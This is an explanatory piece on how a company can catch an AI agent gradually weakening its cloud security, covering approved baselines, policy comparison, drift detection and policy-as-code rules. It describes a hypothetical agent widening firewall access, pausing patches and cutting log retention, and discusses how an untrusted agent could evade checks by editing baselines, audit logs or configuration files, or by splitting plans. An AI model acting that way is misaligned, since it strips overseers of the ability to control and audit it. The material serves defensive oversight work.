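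Users also gradually weaken the approval process itself by writing rules that let some commands run without interrupting them with a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule, and Anthropic found that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Inside Anthropic, it also stopped an agent from using a role with full administrative control when the agent needed only read-only access to billing data. Anthropic sells the product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is hard to dismiss.

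Even a monitor that never tires still checks each action on its own. Auto mode counts blocked actions and returns control to the user after three in a row or twenty in a session. But actions that the classifier allows don't add to that count, even if they looked suspicious, and gradual weakening consists mostly of actions that a monitor would allow. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

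People may review an agent's changes better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Many of those rejections surely reflect taste or a misunderstood task rather than safety concerns, but they suggest users read the plans. The bicycle company's engineer might notice more in one monthly list of every change to firewalls, permissions, patches and logs than in sixty separate prompts.

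## Comparing a configuration with an approved baseline

An engineer with a monthly list of changes still has to work out what they add up to. The bicycle company could avoid this by comparing its configuration on 30 June with a fixed baseline, the configuration it approved on 1 June. The difference is the net effect of all the agent's changes, however many it made.

### Comparing text and settings

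The simplest method compares two files line by line. If the company kept the relevant settings in one file, a standard comparison tool would print something like this, with a minus sign for the baseline and a plus sign for the current version:

```
- database_open_to: 198.51.100.7/32
+ database_open_to: 198.51.0.0/16
- patch_job: enabled
+ patch_job: paused
- report_program_can_read: sales/*
+ report_program_can_read: *
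- log_retention_days: 365
+ log_retention_days: 30
```

An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash is how many of them, counting from the left, must match. Only one address matches a /32, while 65,536 (2¹⁶) match a /16 because the last 16 bits can be anything.

June's restarts and repaired jobs don't appear in the list of differences because they didn't change any settings, though the extra disk space would add a few lines. For a company this small, reading the list once a month may be the easiest useful check. It would miss a setting that the agent changed and then changed back between checks.

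Text comparison works less well on large files, because it also reports reordered lines and new spacing. A program can avoid this by reading both files into setting names and values, then comparing the values. It can also detect that 30 days is less than 365, so the company can specify whether a higher or lower value is weaker for each setting.

This method fails when an effect depends on several settings together. If the agent replaced the /16 range with the two /17 ranges that make it up, the program would report one deleted rule and two new ones, although the firewall would admit the same addresses.

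People also have trouble recognizing when two differently written policies allow the same access. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) showed 41 graduate students and software engineers two versions of an access policy, a set of rules about who may do what with which files. The versions looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 18 participants recognized that the new version added no access, and only 16 that it removed none. When they had a summary of what each version allowed, 39 recognized the first fact and 38 the second.

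In another task, the policy had one broad rule among several restrictive ones. Of the 41 participants, 16 failed to describe everything the policy allowed when they worked without the summary, and none failed when they had it. Participants always did a task without the summary first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone could have raised the scores on the first task to about 29 out of 41.

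### Choosing the reference point

Suppose the agent had widened the firewall range in four steps, each after another complaint from the contractor:

| Range | Addresses allowed | Growth over the previous range | Growth over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| /32 | 1 | | |
| /28 | 16 | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| /24 | 256 | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| /20 | 4,096 | 16-fold | 4,096-fold |
| /16 | 65,536 | 16-fold | 65,536-fold |

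If the company has a person review any increase of more than 100-fold, comparing each new range with the previous one never triggers a review, but comparing it with the baseline triggers one at the second step, when 256 addresses can reach the database.

The company could set an absolute limit instead of using a baseline. Amazon does this in a feature that stops customers from accidentally making their data public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that the feature treats an access policy as public if it allows requests from more than 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) addresses, leaving aside access limited to trusted parties such as a named account. Amazon chose this number after talking to customers, since a single company can own a block of that many addresses.

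With an absolute limit, customers don't have to say what they intended, but the limit has to be loose enough for the largest of them. If the bicycle company applied the same limit to its firewall, the range of 65,536 addresses would be 1/256 of the limit. The agent could widen the range 16-fold twice more without exceeding it.

### Comparing what two policies allow

A comparison of meaning looks for requests that the new configuration allows and the old one refused. Amazon's tool for this is Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. One of their examples concerns the files of a university course. Suppose that the first of these policies is the baseline and the second is meant to replace it:

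- **Old policy:** Students may read the exam. Teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers.
- **New policy:** Everyone may read every file in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers.

| Request | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| A student reads the exam | Allowed | Allowed |
| A student reads the answers | Refused | Refused |
| An assistant reads the answers | Allowed | Allowed |
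| A student reads the class roster | Refused | Allowed |
| A stranger reads the answers | Refused | Allowed |

An administrator who tested only the first three requests would find no difference. The new policy may even look stricter because it contains an explicit ban and the old one doesn't.

Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. In Amazon's system, a request succeeds if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it, so the formulas look like this:

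```
policy = (allow1 or allow2 or ...) and not (deny1 or deny2 or ...)

old = (student and exam) or (assistant and (exam or answers))
new = (any file in the course folder) and not (student and answers)

newly allowed = new and not old
newly refused = old and not new
```

Zelkova passes the formulas to a solver, a program that either finds a request that makes a formula true or proves that none exists. Here the solver proves that the new policy allows every request the old one did. It also finds requests that only the new policy allows, such as a stranger's request to read the answers, so the new policy is more permissive. If each policy allowed requests that the other refused, they would be incomparable, and if both allowed the same requests, they would be equivalent.

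A company that blocks only "more permissive" changes would leave a loophole. If the contractor's address changes and the agent replaces the old one with the new one, the two rules are incomparable, because each allows an address that the other blocks. They would also be incomparable if the agent replaced the old address with 65,536 addresses somewhere else. The company should therefore check what the new policy allows that the old one didn't, even if the new policy also blocks something the old one allowed.

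Many companies instead search their policies for suspicious text, such as the asterisk that stands for "anyone". Backes and colleagues give an example where this fails. Two policies for a message queue both let anyone send messages if the messages come from one named source. The second policy adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to this condition, which makes it true when a message has no source, so anyone can send messages to the queue. Both policies contain the same asterisk, but Zelkova correctly marks only the second as open to anyone.

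Some of these comparisons could in theory take an impractically long time, but Zelkova solved 99% of a million randomly chosen queries within 160 milliseconds each. Amazon was already running it millions of times a day in 2018. Checking the bicycle company's sixty changes would take a few seconds a month.

Solvers can fail even on simple comparisons. Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues (2023), in *CloudSec*, applied the same method to a research computing platform and analyzed more than 3,000 permissions in one project. They proved that only users in one administrative role could read or write files in a protected folder. But one of their two solvers hung when they checked whether a policy for paths starting with "/sys1" allowed less than a policy for all paths. The other solver proved that it did, but hung on a different pair of policies that the first could handle. Zelkova runs several solvers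 in parallel and takes the first answer. If none finishes in time, it returns "unknown". A company should treat that result as a reason to review the policy, since an untrusted agent could benefit from policies too complicated to analyze.

### Listing the differences

The company can't tell from the verdict "more permissive" what changed. An older tool, Margrave, lists the differences by kind. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) call this change-impact analysis in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*.

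Margrave represents a policy as a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user is a professor and whether the request is to assign a grade. Each path ends in "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or a fourth outcome for combinations that the administrator has ruled out as impossible. To compare two policies, Margrave follows both diagrams at once and records which of the sixteen possible pairs of outcomes each path ends in.

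In one example, a university lets professors assign and view both internal and final grades. It then adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades, but a careless administrator gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave finds eight newly permitted kinds of request, four of which involve final grades, which the change should not have affected. After the administrator corrects the policy, the comparison lists only changes involving assistants and internal grades.

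The university didn't have to write down any security rules in advance. Fisler and colleagues found that someone who read the lists closely could catch most of the errors that formal checks had found. This method suits a company that has never defined what "secure" means for its systems, but the reader must still know which permissions are wrong, just as the university's reader had to know that teaching assistants shouldn't assign final grades.

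The list can also include combinations that few people would think to test. An example in Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* compares two versions of a policy for an academic conference. The versions give different results for a person who is both an author and a reviewer and has been assigned a paper despite a conflict of interest.

Margrave doesn't rank any kind of change as worse than another. Changing "deny" to "permit" is often dangerous, but sometimes the purpose is to publish something, and then changing "permit" to "deny" would be the mistake. Comparison was already fast in 2005. When Fisler and colleagues tested Margrave on the policy of a working conference system, with 50 yes-or-no variables and about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, the comparison itself took two milliseconds. However, Margrave covered only part of its policy language and left out complex conditions.

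Language models can write more readable descriptions, but these need checking. Vatsa and colleagues gave several models real and modified Amazon policies and asked whether each policy allowed particular requests. The reasoning models were right 59% to 68% of the time, when guessing would score about 50%. The best was Grok 3, so current models may do much better. The models' explanations were fluent and consistent even when their answers were wrong. This is a reason not to rely on an agent's own description of a policy it has changed.

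The summaries in the user study came from a tool that combines the two approaches. It derives an exact pattern for the files that a policy covers, and a language model simplifies the pattern. The tool then measures how much the two patterns overlap and returns the exact one if the overlap is too small. For one short policy, the model simplified an exact pattern of more than 4,000 characters to one with two short parts.

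For the requests that a changed policy newly allowed, 88% of the simplified patterns matched the exact patterns perfectly, but 7% had essentially no overlap with them. Vatsa and colleagues recommend accepting only perfect matches for a security review.

### Measuring how much a policy allows

Each of the agent's four 16-fold steps would get the same verdict from Zelkova, "more permissive". Model counting measures the size of the difference by counting the requests that make a formula true. If P₀ is the baseline and P₁ the new policy, the number of newly allowed requests is:

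|P₁ and not P₀|

Allowed network addresses can be counted exactly, but overlapping rules complicate the count. In an example from D'Antoni and colleagues, Alice may connect from one block of 2²⁵ addresses and Bob from another block of the same size, but a third rule bans half of Alice's block. Their method divides the addresses into groups that the policy treats alike: the banned half of Alice's block, the other half, and Bob's block. The solver tests one address from each group and adds up the sizes of the allowed groups, which gives 2²⁴ + 2²⁵, or about 50 million. In a test on 700,000 policies, the method took less than three seconds for 99.999% of them.

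The count is harder to interpret for files and actions. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a mistake from December 2021, when Amazon expanded a policy for its customer support systems and accidentally included an action that reads the contents of stored files. Amazon removed the action after a bot published the change on GitHub and several users there raised concerns.

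| Version | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| Expanded by mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Eiers and colleagues argue that the danger of this action is visible in the count, because removing a different action, which only describes a job, leaves the total at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵. By their own figures, the dangerous action raises permissiveness by only 25%, though they describe the increase as almost an order of magnitude. The corrected policy still allows about 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original, and apparently nobody objected to that increase. The people on GitHub found the problem in an ordinary list of changes because they knew what the action did.

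The huge numbers come from counting every possible file name up to a maximum length, here 100 characters. In a simplified model of the Capital One breach, Eiers and colleagues allow names of up to 20 characters and find that access to one folder, called "firewall", covers about 10²⁰ possible files. If the folder were called "logs", file names could be four characters longer, and the count would be about 19 million times higher with no change in what anyone could read.

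The method allows a company to avoid this by counting only files that exist. If the bicycle company's sales folder holds 500 of its 40,000 files, the change on day 19 increased the report program's access 80-fold. That figure is useful for comparison with a baseline, though it gives a product photo the same weight as a customer's record.

Counting is also slow. D'Antoni and colleagues report that the tool built by Eiers and colleagues took more than 100 seconds on average for simple server policies. That is too slow for a check that customers wait for, but not for a nightly comparison.

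### Who approves a new baseline

A baseline has to change sometimes, because the old configuration stops being right as the company adds servers and suppliers. The main US guidance on this is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019). Its goal is adequate security and minimal risk while the system still does what the organization needs.

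The Missouri Office of Administration bases its policy on the guide. Before making a change, staff must propose it, review it, analyze its effect on security, test it and obtain approval. Monitoring then compares the system with the approved secure baseline to find misconfigurations and unauthorized changes.

In larger organizations, a change control board typically gives the approval. NIST's rule on change control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, calls for audits before and after changes. For high-impact systems, it also requires automated tools that record each proposed change and send approval requests to people the organization chooses.

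This process is good at catching changes that nobody approved, but it is less suited to catching gradual weakening, because the board reviews proposals one at a time, much like a per-action monitor. If the bicycle company had approved all four of June's changes and updated its baseline each time, the comparison on 30 June would have found no differences.

How much weakening can pass review depends on how often the baseline is updated. Suppose reviewers accept a new baseline as long as no address range has more than doubled since the last one. With monthly updates, a range could grow 4,096-fold (2¹²) in a year without breaking the rule. With quarterly updates it could grow 16-fold, and with one update a year it could only double.

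If a company rarely updates its baseline, the list of differences gets longer, most of them are legitimate, and reviewers may start to skim it. One solution is to keep two baselines. The company would update the first after every approved change and use it to find unapproved ones. It would keep the second for a year and use it to find weakening that has accumulated over many changes. Whoever approves the next yearly baseline would have to review all the differences from the old one, including changes approved months earlier.

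The company can also give each approved weakening an expiry date. The pause in patching on day 11 was reasonable during the sale. If the approval had expired when the sale ended, the paused job would have reappeared in the next comparison as an unapproved difference.

Another option is to set a numerical limit on how much a policy may allow. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (2023) describes a method that takes a policy, such a limit, and a set of requests that must keep working, then repeatedly tightens the policy to satisfy both. If the company set the limit from its original baseline, a long series of approvals couldn't raise it.

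None of this helps if the agent can edit the baseline. The agent may propose a new version, but a person should approve it, and the company should store the baseline under an account that the agent can't use. An agent with an administrator's role like the one the bicycle company granted could probably overwrite a baseline kept in the same cloud account.

The first baseline needs the closest review, because later comparisons can only find settings that have weakened since then. Microsoft's storage token gave full control of the account from the day the researchers created it, so a baseline copied from the live system that day would have included the mistake as an approved setting.

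### Changes that a comparison misses

A policy can allow more than before even if nobody edits it. Microsoft's Azure lets administrators use an asterisk to cover many actions at once, and when Microsoft adds an action that fits the pattern, everyone with that permission can use it. In *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, Parisel (2025) built a tool that lists every action such a pattern covers and applied it to Azure's catalogue of 15,481 actions. For about half of the actions, Parisel found a pattern that wasn't obviously broad but also covered actions in an unrelated service. Parisel searched for the worst possible patterns, so the result doesn't show how often customers write them.

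A text comparison with the baseline would find no difference in these cases, so the company should store what each policy allowed on the day of approval as well as its wording. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer could help. As *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* explains, it reduces a policy to a short set of statements about who has access to a resource. A new statement in that set would mean new access, whatever the cause.

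A comparison also doesn't show which differences matter. The cut in log retention and the extra disk space would each appear as one changed number. Margrave and Zelkova analyze access rules, so they don't help with this or with the paused patch job. The company still needs something like an attack graph to find out whether several differences combine into a path for an attacker.

The formal models also have gaps. Eiers and colleagues covered three of Amazon's more than 200 services. Vatsa and colleagues warn that their test policies may not reflect features of real deployments, such as trust between accounts and upper limits on what an identity can do. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* notes that detecting some risks, such as a user gaining extra privileges, often requires analyzing how resources in different services relate.

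Suppose the bicycle company's baseline had let the report program read every file, while a separate rule blocked it from the customer folder. If the agent deleted that rule, the program's own policy would still match the baseline, so a tool that compared only that policy would report no change, even though the program could now read every customer record. To catch this, the company would have to combine all the rules that apply to the program and compare the resulting access with what the baseline allowed.

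## Detecting drift in running systems

A company that uses infrastructure as code has something like a baseline in its files. Configuration drift occurs when the live state diverges from the state declared in those files, so a program can detect it by comparing the two. This check can run daily or even every few seconds.

Most drift is innocent. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with a major cloud provider, reports that engineers bypass the infrastructure-as-code files to fix an outage quickly, try out performance settings or turn on extra logging while they look for a bug. Drift arises when nobody updates the files afterwards.

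If the bicycle company had described its whole cloud account in such files before June, and its agent had made all four weakening changes directly at the provider, all four would be drift.

### From a list of differences to a decision

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is the most widely used tool for infrastructure as code. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains how it finds differences. The command reads the current settings of the resources Terraform manages (such as servers and firewall rules), compares them with the files, and lists the changes that would make the live system match. It doesn't carry them out. For two of June's changes, a simplified list would look like this, with the live value on the left and the declared value on the right:

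```
~ database_firewall
    allowed_range:  "198.51.0.0/16" => "198.51.100.7/32"
~ log_storage
    retention_days: 30 => 365

Plan: 0 to add, 2 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Differences stay on the list until someone resolves them, so a scan on 28 June would show all four of the agent's changes together.

HashiCorp also sells a service that runs a similar check about once a day. HashiCorp's *Use health assessments to detect infrastructure drift* gives an example in which an administrator edits a firewall rule by hand to admit every address on the internet instead of a range of 65,536. The check detects the edit, and the administrator can run Terraform to restore the old rule or update the files to keep the new one. HashiCorp recommends restoring the old rule in this case.

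To fix the bicycle company's firewall, someone has to put the warehouse contractor's new address in the files. Restoring the old rule would lock the contractor out again, and keeping the new one would leave the database open to 65,536 addresses. Making the right fix requires knowing what problem the agent was trying to solve.

Other tools can revert drift without waiting for a decision. Argo CD manages applications on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. According to its *Automated Sync Policy* documentation, Argo CD can check for new versions of the configuration files every two to three minutes and apply them automatically. An option called self-heal also undoes changes to the live system, with a default delay of five seconds between attempts. But self-heal is off by default, so a company that turns on only automatic updates may wrongly believe it has this protection.

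The speed is valuable because attackers can exploit some mistakes well before a daily check finds them. But automatic reversal can undo an emergency repair during an outage. An agent whose repairs keep disappearing may also start editing the files instead, which drift detection can't catch.

### Weakening through the declared files

The main blind spot of drift detection is a change made through the configuration files. If the agent widens the firewall range in the files and then applies them, the declared state and the live state change together. The next scan correctly finds no difference, even though the database is now more exposed.

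CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, has the same limit. AWS's *Performing drift detection on CloudFormation StackSets* explains that changes made through CloudFormation "aren't considered drift". For example, a company might use one template to build copies of a system in several places. If someone then uses CloudFormation to give one copy a different template, CloudFormation reports no drift, because that copy still matches its own template.

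Engineers usually recommend making every change through the files. The more closely a company follows this advice, the less its drift scans reveal about gradual weakening. But files have a version history, and the company can require a person to approve each edit. Drift scans then only need to find changes that bypassed approval, which they do well as long as the agent can't approve its own edits. Since the person still judges one edit at a time, the company should also compare the files with an older approved baseline.

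The approval should cover the changes that will be made. HashiCorp warns that other changes to the system may alter a plan's effect after it is reviewed but before it is applied. Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply that file later, so the engineer can approve the exact steps. For CloudFormation, AWS offers a three-way comparison of the live settings, the last deployed template and the new one. A reviewer can then see whether a seemingly harmless edit would also overwrite a setting that somebody changed by hand.

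### Resources and settings outside the scan

Terraform can't detect drift in resources it doesn't manage, as HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* explains. If the agent creates a second database directly at the provider, no Terraform file describes it, so a drift scan won't report it, no matter how open its firewall is.

Terraform can also miss an extra rule on a firewall it manages. Users can write firewall rules as part of the firewall's own description or as separate resources, and with separate resources, Terraform checks only the rules it manages. Permissions have the same problem. On day 19, the agent could have edited the report program's existing policy, which a scan would normally report, or attached a second policy, which a scan might miss.

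The Chief I/O's *AWS Security Group Rules* describes a team that discovered this gap too late. To correct one value in a customer's database, an engineer opened the database firewall to the office's internet address, then forgot to remove the rule. The team ran a scheduled Terraform check, but it reported no changes for months. Terraform copied the extra rule into its record of the live system without alerting anyone. The team later let in an auditor to win a major customer, and within minutes the auditor got into every customer database from the office network. The story comes from the makers of driftctl, a tool that finds such rules, and they don't name the team.

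The gap is partly a matter of priorities. *Discussion of AWS Security Group Rules for absolute management* quotes a developer of Terraform's Amazon software who ranks drift detection below making infrastructure setup usable and reliable. To close the gap for permissions, another developer, jar-b (2024), proposed in *Exclusive Relationship Management Resources* that the files list every policy a role may have and that Terraform remove the rest. Pulumi (2026) documents an equivalent for firewall rules. These lists protect only the roles and firewalls that have one, so the company also needs a program that finds everything in the account that the files don't describe.

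Even for managed resources, a tool may not compare every setting. According to AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection*, CloudFormation compares only values that someone has set explicitly. A patch job is often on by default, so the files may never mention that setting, and pausing the job on day 11 would then not count as drift. AWS advises customers to set important values explicitly even when they match the default.

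CloudFormation also skips some resource types entirely. If it can't check any of the resources in a group, it still reports the group as "in sync", just as it does for a group it has checked and found correct. The company should therefore count how many resources each scan covered.

Users can tell a tool to ignore certain settings, often for good reason. Argo CD gives the example of the number of running copies of a program, which other software may adjust many times a day. But in an example from HashiCorp, Terraform reports no changes even though a server's system image differs from the one in Terraform's files, because the user has excluded that setting. Adding a setting to an ignore list can itself weaken security, so the list belongs in the company's baseline.

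Finally, like a monthly comparison with a baseline, a scan misses changes made and undone between runs. If the agent opens the database to the internet for one hour, a daily scan has a 1-in-24 chance of running during that hour, and an attacker may need only minutes. The provider's audit log still records both changes, so a program that reads the log can find them.

### Ranking the differences

Long lists of harmless drift can hide the few differences that matter. The free tool tfdrift addresses this by ranking Terraform drift by severity. It rates changes to firewall rules, access policies, encryption key policies and public access as critical, and changes to computing capacity, data storage and encryption as high. Changes to labels and descriptions are rated low, and changes to any setting without its own rule are rated medium.

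Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested tfdrift in an Amazon test environment with 847 resources and 62 deliberately introduced changes. Of these changes, 34 involved automatic scaling, 11 other operational settings, 9 metadata such as labels, and 8 security. Showing only changes rated critical or high cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept 7 of the 8 security changes. Adding an ignore list for expected changes cut the alerts to 12 without losing another security change.

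The paper reports that 94% of security changes were kept, but the count was 7 of 8, which is 87.5%. The small sample matters more than this discrepancy, because a standard 95% confidence interval for eight changes runs from about 47% to almost 100%. Bhagvanthakur calls the figure directional.

The drop in alerts also depends on the mix of changes, more than half of which were automatic scaling. Filtering out only the scaling and metadata changes would have left 19 alerts, including all eight security changes. Ranking with the ignore list removed seven more alerts but missed one security change. A company worried about gradual weakening may not want to miss that change to avoid seven alerts, though a company with thousands of alerts might accept similar misses.

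The missed change was to a Lambda function's runtime, the software that runs a small program in Amazon's cloud. tfdrift rated the change medium. The bicycle company's paused patch job and shorter log retention could easily get the same rating, since neither clearly belongs in the higher categories. A company can add its own rules for those settings, but only if it thinks of them beforehand.

tfdrift also ranks a change by which setting it affects and not by the new value. Narrowing a firewall range therefore gets the same rating as opening it to the whole internet. A comparison of what the two versions allow could tell them apart, and Bhagvanthakur lists ranking by value as future work.

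The test suggests that simple rules can remove much of the noise from a drift report, but it is too small to show how many real weakening changes would remain in the report after filtering. An empty report is also evidence of no drift only if the scan ran. At first, scans failed in 80% of the workspaces (separately managed groups of resources), mostly because tfdrift couldn't find files containing necessary values. A fix raised the success rate to 85%, which still left 15% of workspaces unchecked.

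### When the checker gets wrong information

A company might use another AI agent to look for drift and investigate it. That agent relies on tools that read logs, measurements and settings, and it may not notice when a tool fails. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-agent system designed to deal with this. One agent decides which property of the running system to check and interprets the results, while the other chooses and runs the commands. The first agent can't reach a conclusion about a property until two different commands have tested it.

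Abuzakuk and colleagues compared RIVA with a single agent on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents detect, locate and explain faults in cloud services. In some runs, the tool for reading logs or the one for reading measurements returned nothing and gave no error. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed correctly.

| System | All tools working | Log tool faulty | Measurement tool faulty |
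|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check required | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks required | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks required | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Average accuracy across the two faults was 27.3% for the single agent and 50.0% for RIVA with two checks. The faults had barely lowered the single agent's average, so RIVA had little lost accuracy to recover. RIVA was also well ahead when every tool worked.

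Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of that lead to dividing the work between two agents. But when RIVA required only one check, the same two agents did no better than the single agent, so the second check was probably important even with working tools. Three checks were too many because the benchmark didn't have three different ways to test the same thing, so the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps.

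The tool faults reduced success on some tasks by more than the average. When the log tool failed, the single agent's success rate at locating a fault fell from 22.2% to 11.1%, and RIVA's fell from 40% to 20%. All the agents used gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model, so current agents would probably do better. The benchmark covers service faults in general, so it is indirect evidence about security settings.

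### Evidence the agent can't alter

RIVA assumes that two different tools are unlikely to be wrong at the same time. This is reasonable for accidental faults, such as a tool that returns nothing, but not when the monitored agent can edit a record that both tools read, because a false edit could make both return the same wrong answer. If the agent is untrusted, whether it controls what the checks read matters more than how many checks there are.

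With an administrator role like the one the bicycle company's agent has, an agent may be able to change most of the evidence: the files, Terraform's record of the live system, the ignore list, the scan schedule and the audit log. The audit log needs particular care because it is the only one of these that records short-lived changes. Yang and colleagues treat Amazon's audit log as a complete record of every change, but the Amazon procedures they used to design their tests include one that can turn that log off.

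The live settings are better evidence, because an agent that can change a firewall rule still can't normally make Amazon report a different rule from the one in force. Data from inside a server doesn't have this protection. If a scan relies on the server's own list of installed patches, that list comes from a machine the agent may control.

Running the scan under a separate identity helps. AWS's *cloudformation-stack-drift-detection-check* describes a check that another Amazon service runs under its own role, periodically and after configuration changes. According to AWS, drift detection requires permission to read the resources and a few permissions to run the check, but none to change the resources.

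A separate role in the same account wouldn't protect the bicycle company, though, because its agent could delete the role or the check. The company could run the scans from the separate account that holds its approved baseline and keep a copy of the audit log there.

The separate account should also raise an alarm when an expected result doesn't arrive. After a failed Terraform run, HashiCorp's service pauses its daily checks until someone fixes the problem and completes a successful run. During that time, the company using it receives no drift alerts, just as it would if there were no drift.

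### Writing live changes back into the files

Outdated Terraform files are dangerous too. If an engineer fixes an outage directly at the provider without updating the files, the next Terraform run may undo the fix. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues built NSync, which uses AI agents to update the files to match the live system.

NSync starts from the provider's audit log. It discards requests that only read information, and a language model labels each remaining one as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. NSync then works out which changes are still in effect, and an agent edits the files to include them. The agent can't safely test its edits on the live system, so it uses a read-only report of the remaining differences and revises its work until none are left.

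The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases in five public Terraform projects, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 127 of them, the changes had already been undone and the files needed no update. NSync produced correct files on a single attempt 80% of the time, compared with 49% for an agent without its special tools. With three attempts, at least one was correct in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for the other agent. A company's results would be closer to the 80% figure, because the company wouldn't have the researchers' answer key to pick the best of three attempts.

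Accurate files help security as well as reliability because reviewers can see what is running and later drift reports are shorter. NSync can also find resources created outside Terraform, which an ordinary Terraform scan misses.

However, "correct" in this test means only that the files match the live system. NSync currently treats every live change as one to keep in the files, and Yang and colleagues leave the question of which changes to reverse for future work. Their test cases include widening access from one address to a range of 65,536, cutting log retention from 90 days to 30, and removing the login check from part of a web service. In each case, the correct answer is to write the weaker setting into the files. The less specialized agent sometimes concluded that it should restore the old settings instead, which counted as an error, although restoring them could well be the right decision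 for a weakened firewall.

If the bicycle company ran such a tool at the end of June and accepted the result without review, all four weakening changes would become part of the declared state, and the next drift scan would find nothing. Any new system built from those files would have the same weaknesses, including servers that the company replaced automatically to get back to a known state. Running Terraform would no longer restore the old settings, and would instead undo any later change to the weakened ones.

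NSync also can't determine from the audit log why a change was made. A person has to supply the reason, which is easiest to find while the change is recent.

The company could still use the tool to draft updates, as long as the agent that made the changes can't approve them. Most updates, such as adding disk space, would need only a quick look. A program could pick out those that loosen a firewall rule or permission, pause patching or shorten log retention, and send them to a person along with the problem that led to the change. If nobody approves one within a week, the company could restore the old setting after checking that this won't cause another outage.

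## Security rules written as code

Policy as code can stop a weak setting before it goes live, whereas a drift scan finds it only afterward. Security staff write their rules in a form that a program can enforce. The program checks each proposed change against the rules, then allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval.

The most useful rules against gradual weakening are invariants, security properties that must hold after every change. For example, an invariant might be "No more than 256 addresses can reach the stock database." It applies no matter who makes the change or how many changes came before.

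### How a rule decides

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a free program that evaluates security rules written as code. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* explains how OPA checks a Terraform plan. Terraform first writes the plan to a file that lists each resource with its settings before and after the change. OPA then applies the rules to the file and returns a decision. HashiCorp's paid service automates these steps. According to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*, a rule in that service returns a list of violations, and the plan passes if the list is empty.

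The bicycle company could write its rule like this:

```
Refuse a change if, afterwards,
    more than 256 addresses can reach the stock database, or
    the patch job is paused, or
    the report program can read any folder but the one it needs, or
    the company keeps its logs for less than 180 days,
unless a current exception allows it.
```

All four of the agent's weakening changes in June would have failed:

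| Day | State after the change | Decision | A change that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 addresses can reach the database | Refuse | Admit only the contractor's new address |
| 11 | Patch job paused | Refuse | Pause it under an exception that ends with the sale |
| 19 | Report program can read every folder | Refuse | Give it the one folder it needs |
| 27 | Logs kept for 30 days | Refuse | Keep them for 180 days |

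The agent could still have solved each problem, though keeping logs for 180 days would save less money. The refusal should include the reason, because the agents that Kozak and colleagues tested usually corrected an insecure step when told what was wrong with it.

### Limits on the change and limits on the result

Some rules are based on the size of a change instead of the resulting state. The main example in Open Policy Agent's guide scores each plan by its "blast radius", the amount of the system it touches. Creating a server adds 1 point, creating an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) adds 10, and deleting a group adds 100. A plan passes automatically if it scores below 30 and doesn't change permissions.

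A plan that creates one server and three groups scores 31 and fails. If an agent splits it into one plan that scores 21 and another that scores 10, both pass, and the company ends up with the same system. The score also gives firewall changes no weight, so a plan that opened a database to the whole internet would score zero. This kind of rule is better suited to preventing large outages. Most infrastructure rules check whether any new value breaks a rule, according to Styra's *Policy-based Infrastructure Guardrails with Terraform and OPA*.

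A rule can limit the size of each change or the resulting setting, but only a limit on the resulting setting caps the total loss. Suppose a rule forbids any change that cuts log retention by more than a quarter. An agent could still get from 365 days to 30 in nine permitted steps. If the rule instead required logs to be kept for at least 180 days, the first two cuts of a quarter would pass (to 274 days, then 205), but the third, to 154 days, would fail.

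The agent can still weaken a setting as far as the limit allows. If the company needs its logs for a year, a minimum of 180 days lets the agent halve the retention period without anyone's approval. The company should therefore set each limit close to what it needs, even if this means handling more exceptions.

### Three places to enforce a rule

A company can check a change when someone proposes an edit to the configuration files or when a tool applies the change. It can also check changes through a limit on the whole cloud account.

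| Where | Example | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an edit is merged | OPA on a Terraform plan | Changes made through the files | Changes made directly at the provider |
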